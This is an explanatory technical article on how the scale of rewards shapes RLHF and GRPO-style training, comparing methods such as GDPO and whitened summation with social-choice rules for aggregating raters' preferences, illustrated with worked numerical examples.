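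### How the unit changes behaviour

An agent that maximizes expected utility makes the same choices if we double its utilities. A language model trained in the usual way doesn't, because developers also penalize it for moving away from a reference model, typically the version from before this stage of training. If π(x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer x, and π_ref(x) is the same probability for the reference model, training maximizes

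Σ π(x)r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)),

where β sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another makes no difference, so r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β).

The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels when we make the probabilities sum to 1, but the unit doesn't. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If the reference model gives x and y equally often and x's reward is 1 unit higher than y's, the trained model gives x 73% of the time when β is 1. If we double the rewards or halve β, it gives x 88% of the time.

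The unit can also vary between prompts. Suppose raters care equally about two topics but are tired when they judge the second, so they judge it less consistently. As a result, the better answer's reward is 2 higher than the other's on the first topic but only 0.5 higher on the second. With β = 0.5, the trained model gives the better answer 98% of the time on the first topic and 73% on the second.

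For the two groups of raters, β determines how the model treats a near tie. Suppose the reference model gives x and y equally often.

| β | Chance of x, pooled reward | Chance of x, average of separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 36% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | almost 100% |

When β is 1, the pooled model reproduces the raters' choices. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). They assume that utilities are linear in the features of the answers and that users' queries resemble the training queries. Under these assumptions, a model fitted to pooled choices has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random rater for each query and following their choice.

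Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that RLHF gives a slim majority everything. They consider RLHF without a penalty, which is the limit as β approaches 0, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

### Training on several rewards at once

Developers often train a model on several rewards, such as one for correct answers and one for following a required format. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

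Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit of the total. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes that multiplying a single reward by a positive number leaves its standardized values unchanged. Doubling the reward therefore no longer has the same effect as halving β. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when the group has only two answers, standardizing preserves only which one has the higher reward.

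But the units of the separate rewards still matter, because GRPO adds the rewards before it standardizes the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) proposes dividing each reward by its own standard deviation within the group and then adding the results. This is variance normalization, with rewards in place of people or moral theories and the sampled answers as the options.

Their main argument is that GRPO loses information. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two sampled answers, one of which earns neither reward. GRPO gives that answer −0.71 and the better one 0.71, whether the better one earns one reward or both. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so the model learns more from an answer that is better in both ways. In tests on competition mathematics with rewards for accuracy and brevity, GDPO raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3 percentage points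 for one small model and 2.3 for another.

These results show that GDPO is useful for training, but not that equal variance gives each reward the right importance. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reward for correctness runs from −3 to 3 and the reward for format is 0 or 1. Suppose a group contains two perfect answers in the wrong format and two terrible answers in the right format. The raw totals are 3 and −2, so GRPO scores the perfect answers higher. The standard deviations are 3 and 0.5, so after GDPO normalizes each reward, all four answers tie, because each is one standard deviation above the mean on one reward and one below it on the other.

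Developers can correct this by giving correctness a larger weight, but the effect of a weight depends on which answers the model happens to sample. If 8 of 16 answers have the wrong format, the standard deviation is 0.5 and a format error lowers an answer's score by 1/0.5 = 2. If only one answer has the wrong format, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the same error lowers the score by 4.1. Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to get, the model may optimize mainly for that one whatever the weights are. They recommend giving credit for the easy reward only when the answer also scores well enough on the hard one.

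*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) keeps the unit stable by calculating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from the answers the model gives before training starts. This is like the broad scaling proposed for moral theories, with the starting model's answers as the measure. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), another method, GOPO, discards the sizes of the rewards and uses only each answer's rank in its group. That avoids choosing a unit, but the gap between two answers' ranks grows when more answers are added between them.

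Scaling rewards to equal variance also doesn't correct for overlap between them. If two rewards nearly always rise and fall together, whatever they have in common counts twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that removes the correlations between rewards before adding them. The method had a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, but it was no more accurate on new tasks.

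The method can also turn a reward into a penalty. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, it penalizes the second reward whenever their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights and two nearly identical rewards, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Whether correlation needs correcting depends on what the weights are for. Olaleye and colleagues accept that no correction is needed if the weights represent how much each raw reward matters.

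### Rules that need no common unit

We could instead combine people's preferences using only their rankings of the answers. Suppose 40% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% of raters prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so every answer loses to another in a majority vote.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
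| Borda score | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.425 |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Random rater's favourite | 40% | 35% | 25% |

RLHF with a very small penalty would almost always give B, which has the highest Borda score. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that no other answer or lottery beats it on average. Here it gives B the lowest probability. For example, the lottery ties with A on average because it picks B 20% of the time, which loses to A by 30 percentage points, and C 30% of the time, which beats A by 20 points. NLHF trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against other versions of itself. If one answer beats every other, the maximal lottery always selects it, however narrow the majorities.

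These rules still give less influence to people who choose less carefully. In the example with two groups, 60% of raters prefer y, and y wins most comparisons. If those raters paid less attention and picked x with probability 0.30 instead of 0.15, x would win 57.6% of comparisons, and a maximal lottery, which never adds up utilities, would always select x.

Picking a random rater's favourite gives each answer a probability equal to the share of raters who rank it first. Nobody can gain by misreporting, since a rater's report matters only when that rater is picked. But we can't calculate these shares from pooled comparisons. If half of raters rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but then half the raters rank B first instead of none. Kim and colleagues therefore work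 out which shares are compatible with the comparisons and choose probabilities that guarantee each group at least some fraction of its share.

Following random raters doesn't account for how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all of the achievable total utility when a few people care a lot about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. On four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, it lost only a limited part of that utility. They measured the loss by adding up fitted preferences, so this finding also depends on the noise unit.

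Multiplying people's utilities, as the Nash product does, makes their units irrelevant but requires a zero point for each person, which comparisons don't provide. It also requires more data. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, we can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is split between strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to find out how preferences are distributed.

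Another option is to limit how much anyone can lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize the total of people's fitted utilities, subject to a floor such as leaving nobody worse off than if the system chose at random. Maximizing the total requires a common unit across people, but checking the floor doesn't, because it only compares two options for the same person.

A chatbot can avoid some conflicts by giving different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a single system that takes account of which groups a user belongs to. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. They defined six overlapping groups based on characteristics like age and coffee expertise. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28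 for NLHF and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. They calculated these figures using rescaled ratings as utilities, which required treating a step on one person's rating scale as equal to a step on another's.

If everyone in a group has the same favourite, for example when choosing coffee, the system can choose it without knowing how strongly anyone prefers it. This doesn't work for allocating a kidney, because one decision affects every patient on the list.
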